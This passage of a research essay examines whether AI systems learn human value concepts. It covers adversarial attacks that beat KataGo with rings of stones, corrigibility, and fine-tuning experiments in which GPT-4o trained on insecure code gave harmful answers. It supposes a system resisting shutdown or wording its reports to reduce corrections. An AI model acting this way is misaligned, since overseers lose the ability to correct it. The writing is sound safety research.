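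The study had four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the teaching. The players may also have learned to guess what AlphaZero would do without understanding why, though their comments suggest that they did understand the plans. According to Schut and colleagues, the new concepts often combined familiar ones in ways that go against the usual principles of chess, so the grandmasters may already have known most of the underlying concepts.

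The study shows that people can learn some of a superhuman program's concepts. It can't show how many they could not learn, because the method discarded concepts that the AI student failed to learn, and looked only for concepts that a single direction can represent. Chess is also a narrow domain, in which people and AlphaZero use exactly the same pieces, moves and definition of winning. A hospital could not assume that its AI system shared its definitions so exactly. Even so, the result gives developers another option when a system moves beyond its human concepts. People could learn the system's new concept well enough to decide whether the goal should follow it.

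### Rings of stones in Go

The chess concepts that drifted were means to an end. In Go, whether a group of stones is alive or dead matters more directly, because much of the score depends on it. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. A group is *alive* if its owner can prevent its capture however the opponent plays, and *dead* if not. The rules settle this in every position, so it can't be disputed in the way that jade and brain death were.

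KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, judges which groups of stones will survive in ordinary games better than any professional. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it. The second program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. It built a small living group, let KataGo surround that group with a ring of stones, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

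Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and beat a program based on KataGo in 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help. The attack also worked, though much less often, on two Go programs that other teams had trained separately. Agreement among the models would not have been a safeguard, because they shared a mistake.

Nobody has fully explained the mistake. One conjecture is that the network computes whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone, so in a ring the information goes all the way round and the same empty points are counted twice. Self-play was unlikely to correct the mistake, because such positions rarely came up and neither copy of KataGo could exploit a ring. Search could in principle have revealed the danger by playing the position out, but the capture was usually too many moves ahead.

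People sometimes misjudge whether a group of stones is alive, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept. KataGo's mistakes therefore don't by themselves show that it learned only a proxy that matched the concept in the games it had seen. But once someone points out the ring, an ordinary player can count the empty points around it and see that it is dying, because players know the rule that defines capture and can check their impression against it. KataGo has only its trained evaluation and its search, and it has no way to detect when both conflict with the rule. A system that can reason about what its concepts are supposed to mean might do better, if it uses this reasoning to correct its first impression.

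KataGo's developer added positions with rings to its training, and the retrained program beat the original attacker. In 2024 Tom Tseng, several members of the original team and others trained new attackers that won most of their games against it. They also tried two other defences. One put a program through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and the other replaced the usual kind of network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a transformer. New attackers beat both, and the transformer was also vulnerable to rings, so the weakness was not limited to the older design.

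Each repair taught KataGo about the positions that had already beaten it. An auditor who replayed the first attacker's games against the retrained program would have found that it now evaluated the rings correctly, but would have had no warning of the next attack.

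## Which value concepts are likely to be natural

In Go, the rule of capture settles whether a group of stones is alive, even when KataGo gets it wrong, but no such rule settles whether hospital staff treated a patient fairly or with dignity. If the hospital's AI system has a goal that mentions fairness, it needs the concept of fairness that people have. A capable learner is probably more likely to arrive at some human value concepts than others.

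### What people value and how they value it

Wentworth is confident that the *inputs to values* are natural abstractions but agnostic about whether the values themselves are. Suppose a woman wants her father home from hospital by Christmas. Her father, his home and the hospital are inputs, and how much she would give up to have him home depends on her values. Wentworth later commented that his 70% estimate from 2020 covered the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim about inputs, and that he would now say at least 85%.

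The claim about inputs is meant to make the pointers problem easier, because a variable in a person's model is easier to match with something outside the model if every capable learner would form the same concept.

"Human values are a natural abstraction" can mean that almost any intelligent system would form the concept of human values, or only that systems dealing with people would. One commenter argues that most alien civilisations would have the concept of a sphere, but hardly any would think of the exact shape of a human body unless they met people. Those that dealt with people would soon need a shorthand for it. Human values are probably more like the body shape than the sphere. If so, there is little reason to hope that an AI system would come to value the same things on its own. But a system that works among people could still form the concept of human values, and retargeting the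 search requires only that it has the concept.

The phrase "human values" may cover several things at once. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth distinguishes a person's values, which he locates in the longing they feel when they imagine something, from goodness, which he takes to be whatever messages people spread about what others should value. A gay man in a hostile society may feel ashamed of his attraction to men, but the attraction stays. Wentworth admits that nobody knows whether human values are a single thing.

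The comments show how much the candidate concepts differ. One commenter values helping sick friends but feels only annoyance at the thought of delivering their groceries. Another asks about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has learned that it is wrong. Wentworth answers that the sadist may have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends, and that if nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values those people should do it. A system that predicts people well would need concepts of desire, endorsement and social norms. All three might be natural, and a developer would still have to choose between them. There may also be no facts about what people value. *We Don't Know Our Own Values* argues that people think about their values as if there were such facts to discover, and treats whether they exist as a separate question.

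### Concepts that depend on the mind that applies them

In his 2024 reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky placed concepts about actions and what things can be used for between predictive concepts, such as "electron", and reflective ones, such as "easy to understand". What a person finds easy depends on effort, and an AI system may have nothing that works like effort. It might sort problems by which of seven methods solves them, or only by whether it can predict the answer. He counts corrigibility and human values as heavily reflective.

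The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* lists "appealing" as another reflective concept, but not "apple", "gluon" or "marriage". After a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that a couple were never married while their neighbours say that they were, but the priest and the neighbours apply different rules, and an outsider can learn both sets. To decide whether something is appealing, people consult their own reactions. Much of what people value is like this, because it concerns feelings such as delight and pain, or having some control over one's own future. By contrast, a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the universe only has to know which things are blue.

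One commenter objects that any reflective concept can be restated as a fact about the speaker. For example, someone who studied an alien species could learn to predict what it finds easy without finding the same things easy. This seems right, and it means a developer needs a system that has the concept "easy for a tired nurse" and uses it, instead of its own version, wherever the word "easy" appears in the goal.

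A stronger reply to Yudkowsky is that anything that predicts people well must represent what they value, because people behave enough like agents with goals that modelling them this way saves a lot of computation. The commenter who makes this argument also expects, with less confidence, that a good predictor would represent what people would come to value after more thought, much as someone watching a young cousin grow up can guess what she will care about later. Another commenter objected that people's actions often contradict their professed values. The reply was that a predictor needs to represent both, because people's descriptions of themselves affect what they do. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* adds that "betrayal", "autonomy" and "fairness" are natural concepts, like "tree", for a model trained to predict the whole internet, because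 so many conversations depend on them, though the model would learn them as fuzzily as people do.

These arguments assume a predictor with limited computing power. A system that could simulate the physics of a listener's brain could choose what to say without any concept of values, though nothing close to that is feasible. A more practical worry is that a system may predict actual people's verdicts very well but go wrong when there are no actual people to predict. To judge a situation that nobody has faced, it must rely on an internal stand-in for human judgement that training checked only on ordinary cases. The commenter who makes the argument from prediction accepts that it gives no reason to think the system will act on the values it represents.

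### Five tests for a value concept

These positions, together with the conditions on natural latents, suggest five tests for a concept before anyone writes it into a goal:

1. Many separate parts of the world indicate it.
2. Its boundary doesn't depend on who is judging.
3. Any good predictor of human affairs needs it.
4. Its signs still go together in unusual conditions.
5. People agree about how to apply it.

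The first test is redundancy in everyday words. The second comes from Yudkowsky, the third from the reply to him, and the fourth from how ventilators affected the concept of death. The fifth reflects Wentworth's main reason for doubting that human values are natural, which is that they differ so much between cultures.

A concept can fail the second test and still be usable if it passes the third, because even if its boundary depends on human minds, a system can learn that boundary as a fact about them. The fourth test matters more as a system becomes more capable, since a capable system can create the unusual conditions itself. Agreement among people is the weakest evidence of the five because people can agree on a mistaken concept, as chemists once did with phlogiston.

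The table applies the tests to nine concepts. The ratings, and the conclusions in the discussion that follows, are judgments rather than measurements, and some ratings could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Concept | Many signs | Independent of the judge | Needed to predict people | Holds in unusual conditions | People agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human organism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
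| Pain | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cooperation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honesty | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Consent | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Fairness | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Dignity | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Flourishing | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Corrigibility | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |

### Bodies and pain

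"Human organism" is the safest of the nine concepts, provided that developers write separate rules for borderline cases. A face, a voice, a footprint or the DNA in a single hair root is enough to identify a human being, and a biologist from any culture would classify nearly every case the same way. Embryos are harder to classify because they can split into identical twins for about two weeks, so it is unclear whether an embryo that young is already one organism. A digital copy of someone's mind, if anyone ever made one, might be a person without being an organism. A goal of protecting human organisms would then not cover the copy, and no biological discovery would show whether that was a mistake.

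Pain has many signs too. People cry out, pull away, sweat, guard the injured place and report that it hurts. These signs do not always accompany pain. Surgery often involves a drug that paralyses the patient's muscles, and rarely the anaesthetic fails while the paralysis lasts, so the patient may be awake and in agony but unable to move or speak. In a rare condition called pain asymbolia, patients say that they feel pain but do not seem to mind it. Someone who wants to reduce pain usually wants to reduce the distress, which accompanies the sensation in nearly everyone without this condition.

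An AI system may have no internal state like pain, so it would have to learn about pain from external evidence, as a doctor who had never felt any would. That should work for most human patients, and perhaps for other mammals. But an AI system with the goal of reducing pain on a hospital ward would control drugs that can hide pain without relieving it, so the goal should refer to the nerves and brain as well as to behaviour. "Pain" is a good candidate for a natural concept when applied to people in ordinary conditions, but a doubtful one for octopuses or AI systems.

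### Cooperation, niceness and honesty

Cooperation can be described without mentioning anything human. Suppose that helping costs the helper *c* and gives the other party a larger benefit *b*. Two helpers do better than two who refuse, but each would do better still by refusing while the other helped. Helping can spread anyway if helpers tend to meet other helpers. If *r* is the extra chance of meeting a helper that comes from being one, helping pays when

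r × b > c

If cooperating brings a benefit three times its cost, the correlation *r* between the parties' choices has to be more than a third for cooperation to be worthwhile. *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with the main explanation of human niceness based on this correlation. Genes spread geographically, so neighbours tended to share strategies, and they also dealt with each other repeatedly. The same source expresses doubt that this carries over to powerful AI systems, which have little reason to treat their choices as correlated with ours. For such a system *r* would be near zero, so it could understand cooperation perfectly and still have no reason of this kind to cooperate.

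Cooperation is likely to be a natural concept once someone has specified the parties and their interests. Without that, "promote cooperation" is a poor goal, because three companies that agree to keep an antibiotic expensive are cooperating with one another at the patients' expense.

People usually hope that an AI system will be nice, which includes caring about the other party. Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, argues that training is unlikely to produce this. Our kinder ancestors had more children, presumably because kindness helped them form alliances and win trust. But there are other ways to win trust, such as a long record of honesty, a mind that others can read, or merging with one's allies. Human niceness also depends on how far people adopt another's aims, how long they are patient, how they guard against fakers, which kinds of cheating matter to them, and where tolerance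 ends and friendship begins. Even with only two possible answers to each of these five questions, there would be 32 kinds of niceness.

Soares also suspects that empathy depends on a quirk of human brains. If people use the same machinery to model others as to model themselves, imagining someone else's pain can easily hurt. An AI system with separate machinery might not develop empathy from the same training. If it did become nice, it might stop being nice after reflecting on its own behavior. For example, if it noticed that it was nice only when a smiling person was in front of its camera, it could resolve the inconsistency by extending its niceness to distant people or by dropping it. Soares calls his specific examples implausible and uses them to show how sensitive the outcome is to details.

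Most of this concerns whether an AI system would *become* nice. A developer who wants to point a system at niceness only needs the system to have the concept, and a system that lacks empathy can still know what people count as nice. But the argument about detail also applies to having the concept, because a system can't work out the specifics of human niceness without studying people. Wentworth partly agrees. He thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely than "human values" to be natural abstractions, but is not highly confident, and he accepts that the human versions may be natural only in an environment made up mainly of human minds. One commenter would have titled the essay "Niceness is contingent", since nice behaviour turns up often and reliably in nature. On that view, something like niceness is natural, but its human form has to be learned from humans.

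Honesty has less of this detail. Roughly, an honest person says what they believe and doesn't try to mislead. A long record of statements that can be checked against the facts is much better evidence of honesty than a single statement. Any agent that trades needs to know whose word to trust, and Soares includes an honest record among his substitutes for kindness, which suggests that the concept is useful to very different minds. The record is only a proxy, because a swindler can build a perfect one in preparation for one big lie.

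Honesty is harder to apply as a concept when the speaker is an AI system. Suppose one part of the ward system's network estimates that a patient will die within a week, and another part, which writes to the family, produces the sentence "She is comfortable and improving." The sentence is a lie only if the estimate counts as what the system believes, and a network may have several conflicting estimates, none of which takes precedence. People can usually infer what another person believes, but when the system judges itself, what it believes depends on its own workings, as Yudkowsky warns. Honesty is therefore a good candidate as applied to people, but developers have to say what counts as a belief before they can apply it to AI systems.

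### Consent, fairness and dignity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts *thick* concepts such as "kind", "tactful" and "cruel", which describe as well as evaluate, with *thin* ones such as "right" and "bad". In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell suggested that evaluative concepts are *shapeless*, meaning that the actual and possible things a concept correctly applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. For example, sitting with a frightened patient can be kind, and so can telling her a hard truth or leaving her alone. Someone who did not see why people value these acts would not know what else to count as kind.

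If McDowell is right, no simple summary of movements and sounds captures kindness, so it can't be a natural latent over those observables. But kindness also leads to gratitude and friendship, and a system that predicts people could learn the concept from those. It would then depend on people as judges, and its concept could become unreliable if it learned to produce gratitude directly. Critics of McDowell's claim, known as shapelessness, reply that people learn these words from a limited number of examples and mostly agree about new cases, so there must be a pattern to learn. A defender can answer that human learners already share the relevant concerns. Nonhuman learners are a better test, although language models learn from text full of human verdicts.

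Consent shows what can happen when a system can influence the judges. A patient consents to an operation if she understands it, is free to refuse and agrees. The usual signs are a signature, a spoken yes, an ability to explain the operation in her own words, and no complaint afterwards. A ward system that can predict how each patient will respond to each description of an operation could pick the one that gets a yes. All the signs may then be present, and the patient may be glad afterwards. People disagree about how much steering is compatible with consent, and they have never had to settle the question for a persuader this good. "Do not operate without consent" can still work as a rule for a system with no influence over the conversation, but "Maximise the number of patients who consent" would push a system that can steer the conversation towards cases where people disagree about whether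 the patient has consented.

Fairness splits into several exact concepts. Suppose a hospital uses a program to flag patients who are likely to relapse. Its error rates are the same in two districts, where it catches 80% of the patients who will relapse and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Will relapse | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
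| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The program treats the districts equally in that a patient who will relapse has the same chance of being flagged in both, but unequally in that a flagged patient is much less likely to relapse in District B. When the districts differ in how many patients relapse, no imperfect program can equalise both its error rates and what its results mean. Capable systems would probably agree on this arithmetic and could understand each definition of fairness clearly, but people would still disagree about which one deserves the name. "Fairness" is therefore a poor goal, while a particular definition that the people affected have chosen could be a good one.

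"Dignity" is the least likely of the three to be natural. Philosophers use the word both for a worth that every human being has and can't lose, and for a way of treating people, which can be lacking. People also disagree about which treatment is undignified. When an old man falls at night and his two children consider putting a camera in his bathroom, one may find the camera degrading, while the other thinks it is more degrading to lie on the floor until morning. There are few signs of dignity apart from what people say and how embarrassed they look, and a system could reduce embarrassment by getting people used to undignified treatment. A system that predicts human behavior would need to learn what people find undignified, since they sue, march or refuse treatment over it, but it would learn a separate boundary for each community and sometimes for each member of a family. Hospitals would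 do better to give a system specific rules that patients can choose, such as knocking before entering and asking who should hear a diagnosis, than to give it dignity as a goal.

### Would another community mean the same by "good"?

Thin concepts such as "good" and "right" have even less descriptive content to fix their meaning. In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment to them. Suppose that the actions people on Earth call "right" are the ones with the best consequences, and that this causes people to use the word as they do. On *Moral Twin Earth*, people also use "right" to guide action, praise and blame, but they call actions "right" because those actions conform to certain duties, whatever the consequences.

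A traveller who learned the chemistry would conclude that the two planets had different liquids and that nobody was mistaken. But Horgan and Timmons think the traveller would conclude that the two communities disagreed about what is right. If "right" referred to whatever regularly causes its use, as "water" seems to, the communities would have nothing to disagree about. Horgan and Timmons were arguing against naturalist moral realism, the view that moral properties are natural properties that people can investigate much as scientists investigate water.

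In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) argues that the Moral Twin Earth argument never worked against its first target, Richard Boyd's theory of reference, because that theory also includes a condition about knowledge. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if people's use of the word tends over time to bring their beliefs closer to the truth about that property. Two groups can therefore be prompted to use a word by different things and still refer to the same property. Other critics deny that people must share a meaning to disagree.

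The story suggests that, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, an AI system's goal can depend on whose judgements supply the training labels. "Has the best consequences" and "conforms to these duties" could both be natural concepts, and an AI system that visited both planets would acquire both. Training it on one community's judgements would attach the goal to that community's concept, but the naturalness of the two concepts would not show which one the goal *should* follow. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, makes a similar point about people. A visitor who knew everything about what is right in both Earth's sense and the twins' sense would still have to decide which to consult before acting, and no theory of what the words mean would settle that choice.

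Some philosophers hope that the two communities refer to the same property after all. David Lewis proposed that what a word refers to depends partly on how well a candidate fits people's use of the word and partly on how natural the candidate is. Every use of "tree" so far also fits "tree or, after the year 2100, lamp post", but the word means tree because that is a far more natural category. Philosophers call such a category a *reference magnet*. Several theorists have applied this idea to morality (Mokriski 2020, *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth*). If one moral property is especially natural, people on both planets could refer to it even though they use the word differently.

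David Lewis's idea of natural properties is the philosophical idea closest to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the two define naturalness differently. For Lewis, natural properties are fundamental or have short definitions in fundamental terms. Wentworth looks for information that survives at a distance. Temperature does very well by that standard, although its definition in terms of particles is long. Nobody has shown that any moral property stands out by either standard.

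A magnet could also pull a word away from what people care about. Suppose one candidate meaning for "right" matches 90% of people's judgements and takes 10 bits to state, while another matches 95% and takes 40 bits. If a learner picks the candidate with the fewest total bits for the definition and its exceptions, as in the earlier calculation about nurses' labels, it chooses the simpler one until it has about 164 judgements and the more accurate one after that. Under this particular trade-off, which Lewis did not propose, naturalness settles the meaning of a moral word only while there is little evidence about how people use it.

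Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, gives another explanation of why the meaning of "wrong" is stable. He starts from radical interpretation, the idea that the correct reading of a mind's concepts is the one that makes best sense of the thinker, which he takes to include the thinker having good reasons. If a community uses a concept to decide what to avoid and whom to blame, and wrongdoing is what it makes sense to blame people for, then the concept refers to wrongness, even if the community applies it badly. On this account, the meaning is stable because the concept guides the thinker's own conduct. A system that only predicts what people will call wrong doesn't use the concept this way, so the account doesn't guarantee that the system's concept has the same stability.

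An Aristotelian approach is more helpful for *flourishing*. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* follows the philosopher Peter Geach, who compared "good" to words like "big", which need a noun to complete their meaning. A good knife is good as a knife, and what is good for a cactus will kill a fern. Whether a fern flourishes is largely a biological fact with many signs, such as its colour, growth and spores. Human flourishing also has many signs, such as health, friendship and absorbing work, and most people recognise when it is clearly absent.

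People disagree about how to weigh the signs of flourishing. A Carmelite nun who gives up marriage, money and most conversation may think she is flourishing, while her brother may think she has wasted her life. The signs are also less reliably correlated when someone can change the people themselves. For example, a system that could adjust patients' ambitions to match what their ward offered would make them content, and might leave no evidence that they had lost anything. The concept of flourishing is therefore best split into parts and used mainly to detect failures such as malnutrition and loneliness, which are much better defined than a good life.

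### A case for beauty

Beauty seems subjective, so if different AI systems shared the concept, that would be some evidence that other value concepts are natural too. In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) compared how vision networks arrange photographs that people had rated as beautiful, ugly or in between. For each of four networks, he measured how closely the photographs' nearest neighbours matched their nearest neighbours in DINOv2. The match was clearly closer for the beautiful photographs, even in a network trained almost entirely on Chinese data and in one trained only on images, without captions.

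Rusnak found that the beautiful pictures were further from ImageNet than the ugly ones by a standard statistical measure, which counts against the objection that they were more like the training data. They might also have covered fewer subjects, which he showed raises agreement, so he repeated the comparison with only one picture from each subject category and added a collection of mainly Asian art rated by Chinese judges. Agreement was still higher for the beautiful pictures. He concludes that beauty has an objective basis, which people help to bring out through what they choose to make and photograph.

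The networks agree more about which beautiful pictures resemble each other, but this doesn't show that any of them has a variable for beauty or would rank pictures as people do. Networks might also agree more about sharp photographs than blurred ones without having a concept of sharpness. The agreement about beautiful pictures may just reflect clearer subjects in well-composed pictures. The control for subject is imperfect because it used a classifier trained on ImageNet's categories to label paintings. A better test would look for a direction in each network that separates beautiful from ugly pictures in one culture's art, then check whether the same direction separates them in another's.

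### Corrigibility

If most value concepts are too risky to aim at directly, developers might aim at corrigibility instead and correct the system when it goes wrong. According to Wentworth, Yudkowsky has some hope that even alien minds would share the concept of corrigibility, but he has also called it "anti-natural". According to *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Yudkowsky seems to expect powerful systems to care only about future states of the world. A system that cares only about how many patients are well next year will resist being switched off if that would lower the number. A score for the final state can't capture whether people can switch the system off when they want to along the way. The essay replies that people have preferences about more than future states, so it would be foolish to build AI systems that don't.

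Wentworth and Lorell offered a reason for optimism in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), which is that a goal that serves a further goal comes with an implicit constraint not to make the other steps harder. Someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if they run out of cocoa, fetching some is only a means to the cake, so they will take care not to smash the eggs on the way out.

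The constraint is broader in a restaurant. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients. Other chefs work beside him, so he puts the eggs back where they will look, keeps his work visible and leaves counters clear. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building a system that has instrumental goals like these and no final goal. It would try not to interfere with what most agents need for most purposes, and its behaviour would be predictable and easy to inspect. If they are right, corrigibility would be one coherent concept, and might generalise to good properties that nobody had thought to request. They say the idea still needs a formal definition and experiments.

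Max Harms, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the chefs help one another because they all want the restaurant to succeed. He predicted that a system built only to serve widely useful subgoals would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He was told that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other agents' plans, because the constraints are meant to be the ones that recur across many goals. Harms found the emphasis on constraints illuminating. He had also pointed out that the story leaves out the restaurant's owner. This seems the most important gap, because a system could stay out of people's way without accepting their corrections. A considerate chef, for example, can keep the counters clear and still refuse to leave when the owner dismisses him.

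Developers may be able to build the second property without relying on the system's concepts. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes requested through designated channels, and describes how to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one without loss of performance. The method elicits predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent an update without penalty, and uses them to construct a goal under which the agent gains nothing by resisting updates. Most of Yudkowsky's worry doesn't apply to this narrow kind of corrigibility, because whether a request came through the channel is a fact about the environment.

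The hard case is a system that influences the corrections it receives. Suppose the ward's administrators read the system's weekly reports to decide whether to correct it. The system can accept every correction and still word the reports so that the administrators send very few. Any report influences its readers, so a rule against this has to distinguish informing the administrators from manipulating them, the same distinction that was missing in the case of consent. People have rough models of this broader kind of corrigibility, such as the civil servant who gives frank advice and then carries out a decision she opposed. But a system can predict people without having a precise version of the concept that covers an adviser far more capable than the people it advises. Developers can probably specify the narrow kind of corrigibility, but they should not count on a system learning the broad kind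 on its own.

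## Experiments on value concepts in language models

Language models learn from text in which people often praise and blame one another, so they are the AI systems most likely to have learned human value concepts. If separately trained models shared the same compact concept of good and bad conduct, a developer could hope to find it in each new model and define the model's goal in terms of it. The best evidence for such a concept was discovered by accident.

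### Training on bad code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that had security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

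Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it doesn't depend on code. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on each set of answers, asked each model 44 test questions, and counted the answers that showed malice or recommended illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave similar results.

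To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. From the thousand features whose activity had risen most, they picked the ten with the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made such answers rarer. The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity had already risen when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model's misalignment score on the test questions was still 0%.

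In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions between 17% and 35% of the time. In control models fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields, the figure never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature connected with attempts to unlock an "evil" assistant produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than fine-tuning did. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

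### One variable for conduct?

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to the earlier calculation about nurses' labels. The model already has variables for the kinds of character that appear in text. Turning up the variable for an unscrupulous character makes insecure code more likely, and this may take a smaller change than learning a new rule that applies only to code. Turning it up also worsens the model's advice about money and health. Their reinforcement learning experiments support this explanation. The grader only scored o3-mini's answers and gave it no bad examples to copy, yet rewarding wrong answers still produced broad misalignment in many of the fields they tried.

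On this account, the models have something like a single broad variable for conduct. Wrong answers in any one of nine fields are enough to shift it, which resembles redundancy.

A system that has to predict human writing would naturally learn such a variable, but the stronger versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis also cover systems that learned from other data. A system that learned chemistry from sensor data would have no reason to distinguish a hero's speech from a villain's. Even in human text, the variable may track how writers portray bad people, which is only a proxy for bad conduct. GPT-4o with the toxic persona turned up writes like a comically evil character, but a hospital administrator who quietly alters a patient's chart would probably write politely. Still, the feature responds to more than style. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming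 tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions but deceived more often in other tests.

To find where these features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the training text therefore matters as well as its moral content, which makes it less likely that fine-tuning simply moves a variable for how bad the content is.

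### Different data, different directions

If every misaligned model had changed along the same internal direction, an auditor could check for that direction alone. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different data ended up with very similar *misalignment directions*. Most of the cosine similarities they measured were above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated ones and negative values mean partly opposite ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more varied training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

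| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

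The misalignment directions matched when both datasets looked like ordinary conversation and diverged when one looked like code, even if the content was the same. An auditor who removed a mismatched direction as a safeguard could therefore make a model worse. Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version of Olmo raised it to 15.28%.

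Li and colleagues think that fine-tuning causes more misalignment on prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. These results are hard to explain if fine-tuning simply switches on a general evil persona, but they are compatible with a broad variable that the model applies more strongly in situations like the ones it trained on.

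A single misalignment score can also hide which behaviours have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data and used matching harmless datasets as controls for 12 of the 13. Misalignment appeared in most models but varied greatly in strength. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusually designed network untouched.

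The usual eight-question test measured the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it left about 40% of the variation in the eight behaviours unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. In natural-latent terms, general badness looks roughly redundant but does not mediate between the behaviours, because knowing how badly a model behaves overall still leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether it lies. The comparison with natural latents is loose, since the study compared fine-tuned models, trained each one only once, and used language models to grade the answers.

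Answer length may also explain part of the apparent evidence for a simple switch. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to return misaligned GPT-4o almost to normal. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw Qwen2.5-14B recover even faster, after about 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They studied one model, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but anyone who claims to have found a variable for conduct should check that it doesn't represent answer length instead.

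### Reward models that rank the same things differently

Developers also train models specifically to judge answers. These *reward models* score each answer by how much people would prefer it, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. If human preferences pointed to one natural concept of "good", reward models with similar training should agree.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten leading open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They also had the models score more than 7,000 things, people and ideas, and compared the scores with a human ranking based on 1.8 million choices from a website where people say which of two items they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models was 0.55, so two models put a random pair of items in the same order a little over three quarters of the time. The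 average correlation between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means they agreed on the order just under two thirds of the time. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, since the website showed pictures and let users judge by their own taste. The models' disagreement with each other is harder to explain away. Their scores also depended on wording, and some answers, including the invented word "sonder", scored highly as both the best and the worst thing ever.

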